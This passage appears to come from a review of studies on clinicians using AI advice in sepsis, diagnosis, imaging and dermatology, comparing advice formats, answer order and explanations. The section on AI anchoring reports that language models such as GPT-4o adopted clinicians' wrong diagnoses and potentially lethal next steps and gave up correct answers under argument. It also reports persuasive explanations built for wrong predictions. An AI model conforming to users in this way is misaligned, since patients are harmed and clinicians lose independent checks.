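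The finding that participants were unbiased without AI is also uncertain. The summaries stated race and religion explicitly; one, for example, said that a man had not drunk alcohol because he was a practising Muslim. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name, an accent or a photograph might have brought out prejudices that these explicit statements did not.

Hammaad Adam, the lead author, told Nadis that an instruction leaves little room for doubt, while a flag leaves people free to interpret the situation themselves. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) offers another reason, from economic theory. It models a recommendation as a reference point against which people judge how their own decision turned out, which gives them a reason not to go against the recommendation even if it contained no new information. An institution can also discourage staff from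 deviating by auditing those who do. Nobody in the hotline experiment faced an audit, so recommendations might influence clinicians more in a hospital than they did in the experiment.

### One recommended treatment or several options

Sepsis often causes dangerously low blood pressure, which doctors treat with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too much fluid can build up in the lungs, and doctors may later have to remove it with diuretics. Guidelines do not settle how much of each treatment a particular patient needs, or in what order.

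In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that advises on sepsis treatment. For each patient, it finds the 100 most similar past patients, groups them by the treatment they received, and ranks the treatments by how many patients in each group died. In the records of 6,928 patients, following the AI was associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions. But the AI did significantly worse in some complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, where its advantage seemed to disappear.

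The researchers wanted to know whether imperfect advice could still help in such cases. They wrote up six complex cases from real patients and recruited 228 American critical care physicians, 78% of whom rated themselves as experts in treating sepsis. Each physician worked through four to six cases, one of them without AI, and chose among 14 to 16 treatment plans. Five experienced specialists had already rated every plan from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the AI's advice. Each patient's highest-rated plans counted as optimal.

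The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice:

- **Recommended Treatment** showed the plan with the lowest predicted risk of death.
- **Options to Consider** showed the two or three plans with the lowest risk.
- **Options to Avoid** showed the one to three plans with the highest risk.

The two lists seemed to protect physicians less well from poor advice. The researchers had expected the opposite, because the lists left more of the reasoning to the physicians.

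| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The only significant difference was between Recommended Treatment and Options to Avoid (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 3.12, p = 0.002). Recommended Treatment also did better than Options to Consider (p = 0.14) and no AI (p = 0.077), but those differences could be due to chance.

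Sivaraman and colleagues had planned to analyse the full seven-point ratings, but made the share of optimal choices their main result because it is easier to interpret. In the planned analysis, the recommendation still did better than Options to Avoid, but the difference was barely statistically significant (odds ratio 1.46, p = 0.049). The evidence for a single recommendation is therefore suggestive at best.

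The gap between 56.3% and 31.8% is also less impressive than it looks. Physicians who ignored the AI would have scored about 47%, and those who saw a recommendation chose exactly that plan in only 26.8% of cases. Surprisingly, the recommendations did no visible harm and may have helped, although they were usually poor.

### Adapting poor advice

Sivaraman and colleagues placed the plans on a grid, with fluids and diuretics on one axis and vasopressors on the other. They called a plan "adjacent" if it matched the AI's plan on one axis and was one step away on the other. If the AI suggested up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, up to a litre of fluid with one vasopressor would be adjacent, but diuretics with several vasopressors would not.

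Physicians chose adjacent plans less often with AI than without it when the recommendation was good (21.3% against 48.7%), but seemed to choose them more often when it was poor (38.8% against 25.5%, p = 0.09). The difference between these two shifts was significant. In the cases with poor recommendations, adjacent plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

One patient had pneumonia and falling blood pressure despite already being on a vasopressor. The share of physicians who chose to add another vasopressor and hold back fluids rose by 18 percentage points when they saw the AI recommend a neighbouring plan. For a woman with a kidney infection, the share who chose to start a vasopressor only if fluids did not work rose by 24 points. The AI could not have suggested this plan, because its options did not include conditional plans.

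Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". In their account, disagreeing with a recommendation prompts physicians to reassess the patient and then move part of the way towards the AI's advice. An earlier study, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn, 2023), found that 24 intensive care clinicians often followed some parts of a sepsis recommendation while rejecting or delaying others. In the new experiment, physicians tended to accept the AI's plan for fluids and change its plan for vasopressors.

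But physicians could have produced the same pattern without recognising which advice was poor, if they always moved part of the way towards the AI's plan (a weight on advice of 0.5, for example). When the recommendation was good, about half of unaided physicians already chose a plan adjacent to the AI's, so a small move would bring them onto the AI's plan. When the recommendation was poor, most started further away, so a partial move would leave them adjacent to the AI's plan. The shift towards the AI's exact plan did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations, which fits this simpler explanation.

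Moving partway toward the AI's recommendation helped in this experiment because the best plan was often next to the AI's poor one. If the AI had been further off, the same habit could have led physicians away from a good plan. There were only six cases, and the 31.8% figure suggests that the recommendation was optimal in about two of them, so the result comes from roughly four poor recommendations. The researchers also added this analysis after collecting the data. To find out whether physicians recognise poor advice, researchers would need to record each physician's plan before and after the advice appears.

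### What the lists did

The "Options to Consider" list produced the clearest undue influence in the experiment. When the list was poor, physicians who saw it chose one of its plans in 17.8% of cases, compared with 1.8% for unaided physicians. The advice made treatments that specialists almost never chose look reasonable.

When the list was good, the share of choices that went to listed plans rose from 29.7% to 57.2%. Good lists attracted about 39% of the choices that would otherwise have gone to unlisted plans, and poor lists about 16%. This comparison, which is closer to how helpful and harmful switching rates work, suggests that physicians had some ability to tell good lists from poor ones. Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that physicians could not, because the shifts toward listed plans did not differ significantly between good and poor lists. However, their test compares odds, which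 makes a rise from a very low starting point look large.

Options to Avoid had little effect, mainly because physicians seldom chose the listed plans anyway. But when the AI wrongly warned against a good plan, the share of physicians choosing a listed plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. A warning can therefore also cause overreliance, even though it leaves every other option open.

### Why the two experiments point in different directions

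All three kinds of sepsis advice named treatments, so none was purely descriptive. The sepsis recommendation was also gentler than the one in the hotline experiment. It described a plan "you may want to consider" and added that the plan had a low risk of death compared with other treatments, whereas the hotline advice stated what participants "should" do. The sepsis experiment therefore shows that one suggested plan may work better than a list of plans to avoid, but not that telling physicians what to do works better than describing a risk.

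The kind of decision probably mattered as well. Participants in the hotline experiment had to choose between the police and medical help, so they could not accept half of a recommendation. Fluids and vasopressors can be given in different amounts, which makes compromise easy. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation with similar decisions, physicians changed their dose of fluids or vasopressors in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. Compromise could explain why a poor recommendation did less harm in the sepsis experiment, but not why the recommendation did better than Options to Avoid, since all the physicians chose from the same plans.

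The errors also differed in how easy they were to spot. A physician can check a treatment plan against the patient's blood pressure, urine output and chest X-ray, and may find that it does not fit. A suggestion to call the police about an agitated man can seem reasonable on its own. The prejudice appears only when someone compares many calls, and each participant saw eight. The doctors who saw Practice Fusion's opioid alert had a similar problem. If this explanation is right, physicians' success at adapting poor sepsis advice is weak evidence of how they would cope with a hidden bias.

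Expertise is a weaker explanation. The sepsis physicians were specialists working in their own field, while the hotline clinicians had to judge whether to call the police, which few of them do regularly. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, two studies found that experts were less likely than others to follow wrong advice. But of the ten studies that looked at expertise and the use of advice in general, five found that experts followed advice less and five found no clear relationship. Expertise also cannot explain the differences within the sepsis experiment, because the researchers assigned the advice at random.

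### Is a list harder to use?

Sivaraman and colleagues think the single recommendation did better because its simplicity left physicians more attention for the patient. The physicians' comments partly support this. Of the seven who wrote that the AI made them think harder about the case, five had seen the single recommendation. One felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". A physician who saw Options to Consider found it frustrating "to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Of those who saw Options to Avoid, 23 said they would rather know what to do.

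These comments come from a minority of participants, and the three groups rated the AI's usability similarly. Physicians also answered a question after each case about how the AI had affected their thinking, which provides more systematic evidence. The possible answers came from patterns of influence identified in Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, in which 25 physicians thought aloud while treating simulated sepsis patients. Across the three groups, physicians who saw the recommendation were more likely to report that it had given them an initial plan and that it had made them second-guess their own. The same physician could report different effects in different cases, but only second-guessing is a sign of more careful thought.

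Listing several alternatives can sometimes make physicians more likely to change a treatment plan. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, gave 402 American physicians two written cases with an existing treatment plan. In one, the physician was about to prescribe an opioid for back pain when an alert suggested one or more anti-inflammatory drugs instead. 30.5% of physicians switched when the alert named one drug, compared with 56.4% when it named two or more. Across both cases, 44.0% switched when offered one alternative and 62.1% when offered several.

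This result contradicts a well-known earlier experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir, in which physicians were more likely to keep the existing plan when offered two drugs instead of one. Altinger's physicians are unlikely to have been choosing at random. If they had been, more of them would have switched as the list grew, but the share who switched stayed between 55% and 59% whether the alert named two, three or four drugs.

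Altinger and colleagues deliberately chose drugs with similar risks and benefits, so a physician only had to decide whether to give up the opioid. The sepsis options could conflict, so the physician had to work out why. The number of options may therefore matter less than whether they agree.

The experiment also shows that a list can be more persuasive than a single suggestion. Listing several similar drugs may make that type of treatment look like the normal choice. Altinger and colleagues cite a study by Tannenbaum and colleagues in which physicians were 11 percentage points less likely to choose aggressive treatments when the aggressive treatments shared one line and each preferred treatment had its own. A designer could use the same techniques to promote a worse treatment.

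### The cost of leaving out the recommendation

Few researchers have compared assertive and tentative wording directly. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only two tested how the AI communicated its advice. One was the hotline experiment. The other, a breast imaging study, found that more assertive advice improved some of clinicians' attitudes towards the AI, but this does not show that they made better decisions.

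Two studies of nausea after surgery offer some evidence from real patients. In a large randomised trial, software showed anaesthetists each patient's risk of nausea and vomiting but did not recommend a treatment. The anaesthetists gave more preventive drugs to patients at higher risk, but no fewer patients had nausea or vomiting. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015) then tested software that showed the risk and a specific recommendation, in 1,483 patients. Anaesthetists gave higher-risk patients an average of 0.5 more preventive drugs than before, and the odds of nausea and vomiting fell by 40% overall and by 55% for patients at high risk.

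The second study compared patients before and after the software arrived, without random assignment, so other changes in care may have contributed to the improvement. It also did not compare the recommendation with the risk score alone. Still, anaesthetists who saw only the risk had already changed their prescribing, but their patients had not benefited, so they may have needed to know how much treatment to give. For a hospital with a reliable tool, descriptive wording could sacrifice much of the benefit to guard against rare errors.

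## Whether the clinician or the AI gives an opinion first

An interface can limit the influence of an AI recommendation by delaying it. In an AI-first workflow, the clinician sees the AI's answer before forming a view. In a human-first workflow, the clinician records an answer, then sees the AI's and may revise. The main argument for human-first workflows is that people tend to anchor, or stay close to whichever answer came first. A radiologist who reads "probably benign" before looking at the image may look for reasons to agree. But clinicians can also anchor on their own first answer, and an AI that receives that answer as input can anchor on it too.

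### The same AI as first and second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders in a trial of 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. GPT-4 had custom instructions to analyse each case independently and then compare its analysis with the physician's. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, the same ones Goh and colleagues had used. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which workflow each came from.

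The 27 AI-first physicians pasted the case into the system and read its five diagnoses and seven next steps before writing their own answers. The 43 human-first physicians wrote their answers before using the system, with their usual resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its analysis, and kept or revised their answers.

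A synthesis screen appeared automatically for the human-first group and was optional for the other group. It was a table of diagnoses showing whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed each one, with a short comment on the evidence for and against it. Physicians could see where they and the AI disagreed, and could then discuss the case with the AI. In 10% of human-first cases, the AI omitted the synthesis.

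The AI-first physicians scored 85% overall. The human-first physicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone and 82% after they saw the AI. There was no separate group without AI. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points, so it could have missed a smaller effect of order.

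Physicians who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16, p = 0.026). The p-value overstates the strength of this evidence because the test treated every case as independent, although each physician contributed about four. A few unusually good physicians in the smaller group could therefore have produced much of the difference.

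The AI-first group averaged 631 seconds per case and the human-first group 688, not a significant difference. Six physicians in the human-first group had not followed the instructions; some had pasted in the case without their answers. Excluding those six raised the human-first average to 723 seconds, and the difference of about a minute and a half became significant.

The human-first physicians' scores on actionable decisions rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%) after they saw the AI's advice. Eight cases rose from zero to full marks, and 11 of the 12 that fell lost only one point out of four. The gains outweighed the losses, but these are raw counts, not switching rates. Nobody recorded how often the AI was wrong when the physician had been right, so the 8% could mean that physicians strongly resisted bad advice or that they received very little of it.

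The AI-first group has no equivalent count because those physicians never recorded an answer of their own. If the AI's advice led one of them away from a diagnosis they would otherwise have reached, the data would not show it. This is a reason to prefer human-first even if the scores are equal, since a hospital cannot measure helpful and harmful switches without the clinician's first answer.

### Usefulness and resistance

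The trial by Everett and colleagues provides better evidence about whether the AI was useful than about whether physicians could resist its influence. No errors were deliberately added to the AI's advice, and the AI alone had a mean score of 87% and a median of 89.5%, which did not differ significantly from the scores of physicians who used it. A physician who copied everything from the AI would therefore have done about as well as one who weighed each suggestion, so the AI-first group's good scores could reflect either better reasoning or more deference to the AI.

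Copying the suggestions lowered scores in Dratsch's mammogram experiment, which Sánchez describes, because some of them were deliberately wrong. Researchers would have to include similar errors in Everett's two workflows to find out which order protects physicians better. Everett and colleagues suspect that AI advice is more persuasive when it comes before the physician has finished thinking.

The trial also leaves unclear how much the collaborative design added to the AI's usefulness. Everett and colleagues credit the design for the improvement of 7 to 10 points, because ordinary GPT-4 had added only about two points on the same cases in the trial by Goh and colleagues. But 32% of the physicians in that earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one. The new workflow also required every physician to paste in the whole case, so a poor question could not limit the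 AI's help.

### When the AI anchors on the physician

In the human-first workflow, the physician's answers also seem to have influenced the AI. The AI had instructions to analyse the case before considering those answers, but it received both in the same message. Everett and colleagues compared 29 AI analyses from each workflow with the human-first physicians' initial answers. The AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received those answers, compared with 3% when it had received only the case. For next steps, complete overlap was 52% and 24%. The researchers thought of this analysis after the trial and it covers only two of the six cases, but a gap of 48% to 3% is unlikely to be chance.

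A physician who doesn't know about this will take the overlap as confirmation. The synthesis screen could make this worse by showing a diagnosis as coming from "both" when the AI got it from the physician.

In the earlier example of 100 cases, if the questions are yes-or-no, the clinician and the AI agree in 62 cases and are right in 56 of those, so an answer they agree on has a 90% chance of being right. Now suppose the AI adopts the clinician's answer in half of the 38 cases where it would have disagreed. They then agree in 81 cases but are right in only 63 of them, or 78%, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. The clinician also has only 12 chances to correct an error using the AI's advice, instead of 24. If the clinician switches answers at the same rates as before, final accuracy falls from 80.2% to 75.1%.

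Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight language models on 61 published cases. Each model analysed a case alone and then with a clinician's notes, under instructions not to mimic the clinician. In one condition, the notes left out the right diagnosis and suggested poor next steps. With these notes, the models listed the right diagnosis an average of 5.4 percentage points less often than they did alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected. Expert raters thought some of the suggested steps could kill the patient, and GPT-4o repeated 78% of those steps in at least one of its 20 runs of each case.

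The models that resisted bad arguments tended to resist good ones as well. When a simulated clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer 97% of the time, and it always accepted a correction when its own answer was wrong. The versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering abandoned a correct answer only 6% to 7% of the time, but they accepted a correction just 26% to 28% of the time. Clinicians who become warier of all advice have the same problem.

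Human second opinions are not always independent either. In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and the second can sometimes see the first one's opinion. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that the readers agreed more often when the first was the more experienced. It found no harm to the service's results, perhaps because following a more experienced colleague is often sensible. That reason does not apply when an AI follows a struggling physician.

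### Keeping the AI's answer sealed

To keep the clinician and the AI from influencing each other's answers, the software can send the AI only the case, store its analysis, and reveal it after the clinician has recorded an answer. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's analysis before entering one's own for models that tend to conform, but protecting the clinician from the AI's influence also requires hiding that analysis until the clinician has answered.

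The AI still has to read both answers to write a synthesis, and Lopez and colleagues warn that anchoring can return at that point. An interface could guard against this by showing the stored analysis word for word beside the synthesis, so that any changes to the AI's original assessment are visible.

Sealing the clinician's answer also prevents the AI from using a good clinician's reasoning. When the notes in Lopez's experiment contained the right diagnosis, the models listed it 20.4 percentage points more often, although some of that increase was copying. Clinicians could still enter their examination findings and leave out only their conclusions. Where sealing isn't practical, a simpler fix is to add a line saying that the clinician is not confident. In the three models on which Lopez and colleagues tested this, the added line recovered the right diagnoses that the models had missed because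 of misleading notes, and it kept the benefit of good notes.

Neither team tested a sealed answer with clinicians. But software that reads medical images usually works this way, because it analyses the image without receiving the clinician's opinion. Experiments on reading order in imaging therefore show how clinicians respond to an independent second opinion.

### Reading order in medical imaging

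In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists were asked to check 40 X-rays of dogs, each for 33 possible findings. A red triangle marked every finding that the AI rated at least 60% likely. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's ratings together with the image, and eight saw them only after making a provisional reading.

The AI-first radiologists agreed with the AI on 91% of findings and the human-first radiologists on 89%. The difference looks small because most findings were absent and nobody marked them. A better test compares findings just below the 60% line with those just above it. The AI gave both sets almost the same probability, but only those above the line carried a triangle. AI-first radiologists marked 20% of the findings just below the line and 48% of those just above, while human-first radiologists marked 25% and 40%. The triangle influenced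 both groups, but it influenced the radiologists who saw it from the start more.

Fogliato and colleagues also looked separately at findings on which they expected experts to agree, where the right answer is more certain.

| Accuracy on these findings | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first | 96% | 62% |
| Human-first | 94% | 66% |

Having radiologists answer before seeing the AI's advice reduced the influence of both right and wrong advice. The human-first radiologists revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and changed about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. Since the AI alone was more accurate than either group (94%, against 91% and 90%), they missed many useful corrections. Answering first took no longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. The human-first group found the AI useful for only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group. With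 so few radiologists, this difference could be due to chance.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people dislike reopening work they have just finished. If so, the size of the task may matter, since these radiologists had 33 answers to reconsider for each image. Clinicians were much more willing to change their answers in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, where they gave one main diagnosis per image before seeing the AI's. They disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments and adopted its diagnosis in 79% of those. They corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. In 33 of those 46, they had originally agreed with the AI, so its diagnosis is unlikely to have caused the error.

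Clinicians who see the AI's opinion first don't necessarily defer to it. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared an AI with a human as the first of two readers. The second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after a wrong opinion from the AI as after a wrong opinion from a human. But final accuracy was lower with the AI first (80.8%) than with a human first (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

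### Advice only when the AI disagrees

An interface can also show advice only when it contradicts the clinician's answer, which saves the clinician's attention for cases where the advice could change their answer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this design with 86 members of the public, who judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. Each participant judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 with the advice beside the photographs, and 40 in which they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed.

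People switched answers 59% of the time when the AI correctly contradicted a wrong answer and 16% of the time when it incorrectly contradicted a right one, so they were far better at telling right advice from wrong than Goddard's GPs.

However, the design showed no advice when the person and the AI made the same mistake, which happened for 26% of the pairs that the AI got wrong. Counting these shared errors, people ended up with the wrong answer for about 38% of the pairs that the AI got wrong, compared with 28% when the advice was there from the start. Kokje and colleagues found that the disagreement-only design did better if they left out the shared errors, but leaving them out removes only wrong answers, which makes the design look better than it was. The AI was wrong about only nine of the 120 pairs, so the ten-point difference may not hold for other photographs. Overall accuracy did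 not differ significantly between advice only on disagreement (93.2%) and advice throughout (92.3%).

In practice, clinicians who know that such a system comments only when it disagrees will read its silence as agreement, and will become more confident in the errors they share with it. The design also requires the system to fix its answer before it sees the physician's diagnosis. Otherwise, a language model could shift its answer towards that diagnosis and stay silent in the cases where the physician most needed it to disagree.

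In another of Kokje's experiments, letting participants request advice did not improve accuracy either. They requested it on 27% of pairs and followed it more readily than advice that appeared automatically.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined disagreements between people and AI in ten datasets, four of them medical. People here were more reluctant to change their answers. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. The table compares the studies that allow this rate to be calculated.

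| Study | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Kept a wrong answer against right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Goddard, prescribing | about 66% | about 62% |
| Kokje and colleagues, face matching | 84% | 41% |
| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | 80% | 66% |
| *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* | at most 72% | at most 16% |

The tasks in the table differ too much to rank the designs, but the results show that committing to an opinion first does not consistently make people more or less stubborn. The face-matching figures may not apply to clinicians. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin-diagnosis experiments in which experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did.

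Berger and colleagues propose that when a person and the AI disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer should break the tie, rather than the first person deciding whether to switch. They calculated from people's existing answers that this would be about 4.5 points more accurate than giving the first person advice. It would need a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The gain comes from accepting more of the AI's right answers. When the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker rejected its answer only 47% of the time, and accuracy was about 12 points lower than with ordinary advice. Cases that the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too, so independence alone is a poor defence against the AI's mistakes.

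### When committing first protects judgment

Giving an opinion first helps clinicians most when their unaided answers are good and the AI is often wrong. In Fogliato's experiment, radiologists who answered first were four points more accurate when the AI was wrong and two points less accurate when it was right. At those rates, answering first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. The AI was wrong about 6% of the time, so answering first would have been worthwhile only if an error caused by bad advice did about eight times as much harm as a missed correction. These numbers are rough because the study had only 19 radiologists, but they show why answering first could suit an unreliable tool yet reduce the benefit of a reliable one.

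The value of having the physician answer first also depends on what that answer is based on. A physician who has felt a patient's abdomen has information that the AI lacks, and should keep a diagnosis based on it. But if the physician is only guessing, writing the guess down may only make it harder to abandon. Confidence is an imperfect guide to whether the first answer is well founded. In the face-matching experiment, people who rightly switched to the AI's answer were no more confident than people who made mistakes.

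What happens after clinicians commit to a first answer probably matters as much. Fogliato's radiologists could simply move on to the next image. Everett's human-first physicians had to keep or revise their answers, usually while viewing a screen that showed where they and the AI differed, and 14 of them changed something without asking the AI a question. The two studies used different tasks, so the screen may not be the reason. Still, requiring a first answer is a forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept advice, and it works only on the part of the decision made before they see the advice. A second step that makes them review each serious disagreement with the AI would address the part that comes after.

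## Whether explanations help people catch wrong advice

If an AI gives reasons for its advice, a clinician who disagrees can check them against what they know about the patient. This may help the clinician catch wrong advice when the reasons don't fit the patient, but plausible reasons can also make wrong advice more convincing.

Three experiments with medical images tested explanations of both right and wrong AI advice. In one, written explanations made lay people follow an AI more closely whether it was right or wrong. In another, explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from a biased AI. In the third, step-by-step explanations made radiologists more accurate, but apparently not by helping them reject wrong diagnoses.

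### Four ways to present a skin diagnosis

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared four displays that an AI could use when diagnosing a skin photograph:

- the predicted diagnosis and how confident the AI was in it
- a heat map showing which parts of the photograph contributed most to the prediction
- three similar photographs of patients who had the predicted condition
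- a few bullet points explaining the prediction in words

Each participant was randomly assigned to one display and to either a human-first or an AI-first order. Everyone answered twice, and AI-first participants gave their second answer with the AI's output hidden.

After a short lesson on the warning signs, the 623 lay participants each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten of them. The 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students had a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, most of which showed one of four conditions, such as Lyme disease. The AI was right about 9.5 of the 12 on average.

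The written explanations came from a different AI than the one that made the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues sent each photograph and its predicted diagnosis to GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, and asked it to explain the diagnosis. They told it to list only signs it was certain of, but did not invite it to disagree. When the prediction was wrong, the explanation therefore supported a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may also have made the explanations sound more confident.

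### Lay people followed written explanations, right or wrong

With the AI's help, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change for each display, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
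| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. Neither differed significantly from the result for the prediction alone (p = 0.18 and p = 0.11), but the gap between them was significantly larger than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). This is moderate evidence that written explanations made people more responsive to the AI. Xu and colleagues tested several displays, and none was clearly best for overall accuracy.

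These figures imply rough switching rates if we assume that people started out about 70% accurate whether the AI was right or wrong. With the prediction alone, they made about 28% of the possible helpful switches and 21% of the possible harmful ones. With a written explanation, they made about 44% and 30%. Both rates rose by around half, so written explanations made people more willing to take advice whether it was right or wrong.

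At these rates, written explanations give higher average accuracy than the prediction alone as long as the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. This AI was right 83% of the time, so the explanations would be worth adding unless an error caused by wrong advice did at least 3.7 times as much harm as an error that correct advice failed to fix. That might well be true for melanoma, since missing a cancer is usually much worse than having a harmless mole checked. The AI's help also did little to find cancers. Accuracy rose by only 0.5 points for melanomas, compared with 11.1 points for harmless moles.

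Better explanations did not protect people from wrong advice. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, written explanations still raised lay people's accuracy by about 9 points more than similar photographs did. When the AI was wrong, highly rated written explanations lowered accuracy by 12 points more than highly rated heat maps did. Each result is one comparison among many, so either could be due to chance.

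In one case, the AI mistook an abnormal but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry, which is a real warning sign but also occurs in some harmless moles. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs and more often cited ones that were faint or only partly present. Practice Fusion's opioid menu similarly misled doctors without listing anything false.

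Orson Xu, the lead author, told Columbia DBMI for *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026) that for inexperienced users "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them". For example, a lay person can see that a mole is lopsided without knowing how lopsided harmless moles can be.

### Did physicians resist wrong advice or have little to lose?

Physicians seemed to do much better. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by about two points or less whichever display they saw, and none of the changes was significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own training and were resilient to the AI's errors.

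Physicians working without the AI put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. Wrong advice can lower accuracy only when it leads physicians to abandon a correct diagnosis, so they had little accuracy to lose. If they abandoned correct diagnoses at the same 30% rate as lay people given written explanations, their accuracy would fall by only about 3.5 percentage points (30% of 11.5). The experiment was too small to detect such a drop, because the margins of error were about 12 points in either direction when Xu and colleagues compared displays on the photographs that the AI got wrong.

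There were very few right answers for the AI's wrong advice to overturn. If half of the 153 physicians answered before seeing the advice, and were as accurate on the photographs the AI got wrong as on the others, they would have started with about 22 right answers on those photographs, or five or six for each display.

Accuracy also doesn't show when the AI's advice leads a physician from one wrong diagnosis to another. Lay people had two options, so anyone who abandoned a right answer ended up with the AI's wrong one. Physicians could choose from hundreds of diseases. If a patient had Lyme disease, a physician who switched from eczema to the AI's suggestion of psoriasis would be wrong both times, and the accuracy score would stay the same. To find out whether physicians resisted wrong advice, researchers would need to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

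Physicians also often rejected correct advice. With the AI, they put the right diagnosis first about 33% of the time, although the AI alone was right about 80% of the time. They made roughly 30% of the possible helpful switches. When all three of their diagnoses counted, using the AI raised their accuracy from 16.1% to 59.6%, about 65% of the possible gain. Many physicians seem to have added the AI's suggestion to their list without putting it first. This is a reasonable way to treat advice they can't verify, but it looks more like general caution than skill at spotting errors.

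Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. Their accuracy rose most with that display (25.8 points) and least with written explanations (17.7 points), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Who counts as deferential?

Xu and colleagues compared physicians with medical students on the same photographs, so the task did not differ between the groups. They called participants "deferential" if they got wrong every photograph that the AI got wrong. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037). It was also 7.3 percentage points lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

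This measure does not distinguish deference from ignorance. A physician who never looked at the AI's advice, and who was right 11.5% of the time, would have about a 75% chance of getting all the relevant photographs wrong and so being classed as deferential. A lay person who ignored the AI would have only about a 9% chance of being classed that way, because the mole task was easier. Students may therefore have seemed more deferential partly because they knew less dermatology.

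The same problem affects the study's finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice. People with poor unaided accuracy are more likely to meet the definition of deferential whatever they do with the advice, so the finding partly results from the definition. Xu told Zewe that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be led astray. This may still be true, and it fits the student radiographers who lost more than others from incorrect feedback.

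### The AI's answer first, with an explanation

The order of the opinions made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group, much as in the diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues. Lay people's accuracy differed by no more than half a point between the two orders. Physicians' accuracy was two points higher with AI-first (95% confidence interval from about nine points in favour of AI-first to five points in favour of human-first).

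Showing participants the AI's advice before they answered seemed to make more of them deferential. The share who were deferential rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people. Among physicians it rose most with written explanations, by 19 points. Xu and colleagues take this as clear evidence for having clinicians answer before they see the AI's advice.

The 19-point difference is weaker evidence than it appears. The 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of display and order, so each group had about 19 people and the difference amounts to about four physicians. Adjusting for the physicians' characteristics reduced it to 12.1 points, which was not significant (p = 0.15). Order had no significant effect among physicians with any of the other displays either, and with the prediction alone the difference was close to zero. The measure also has the flaw described above.

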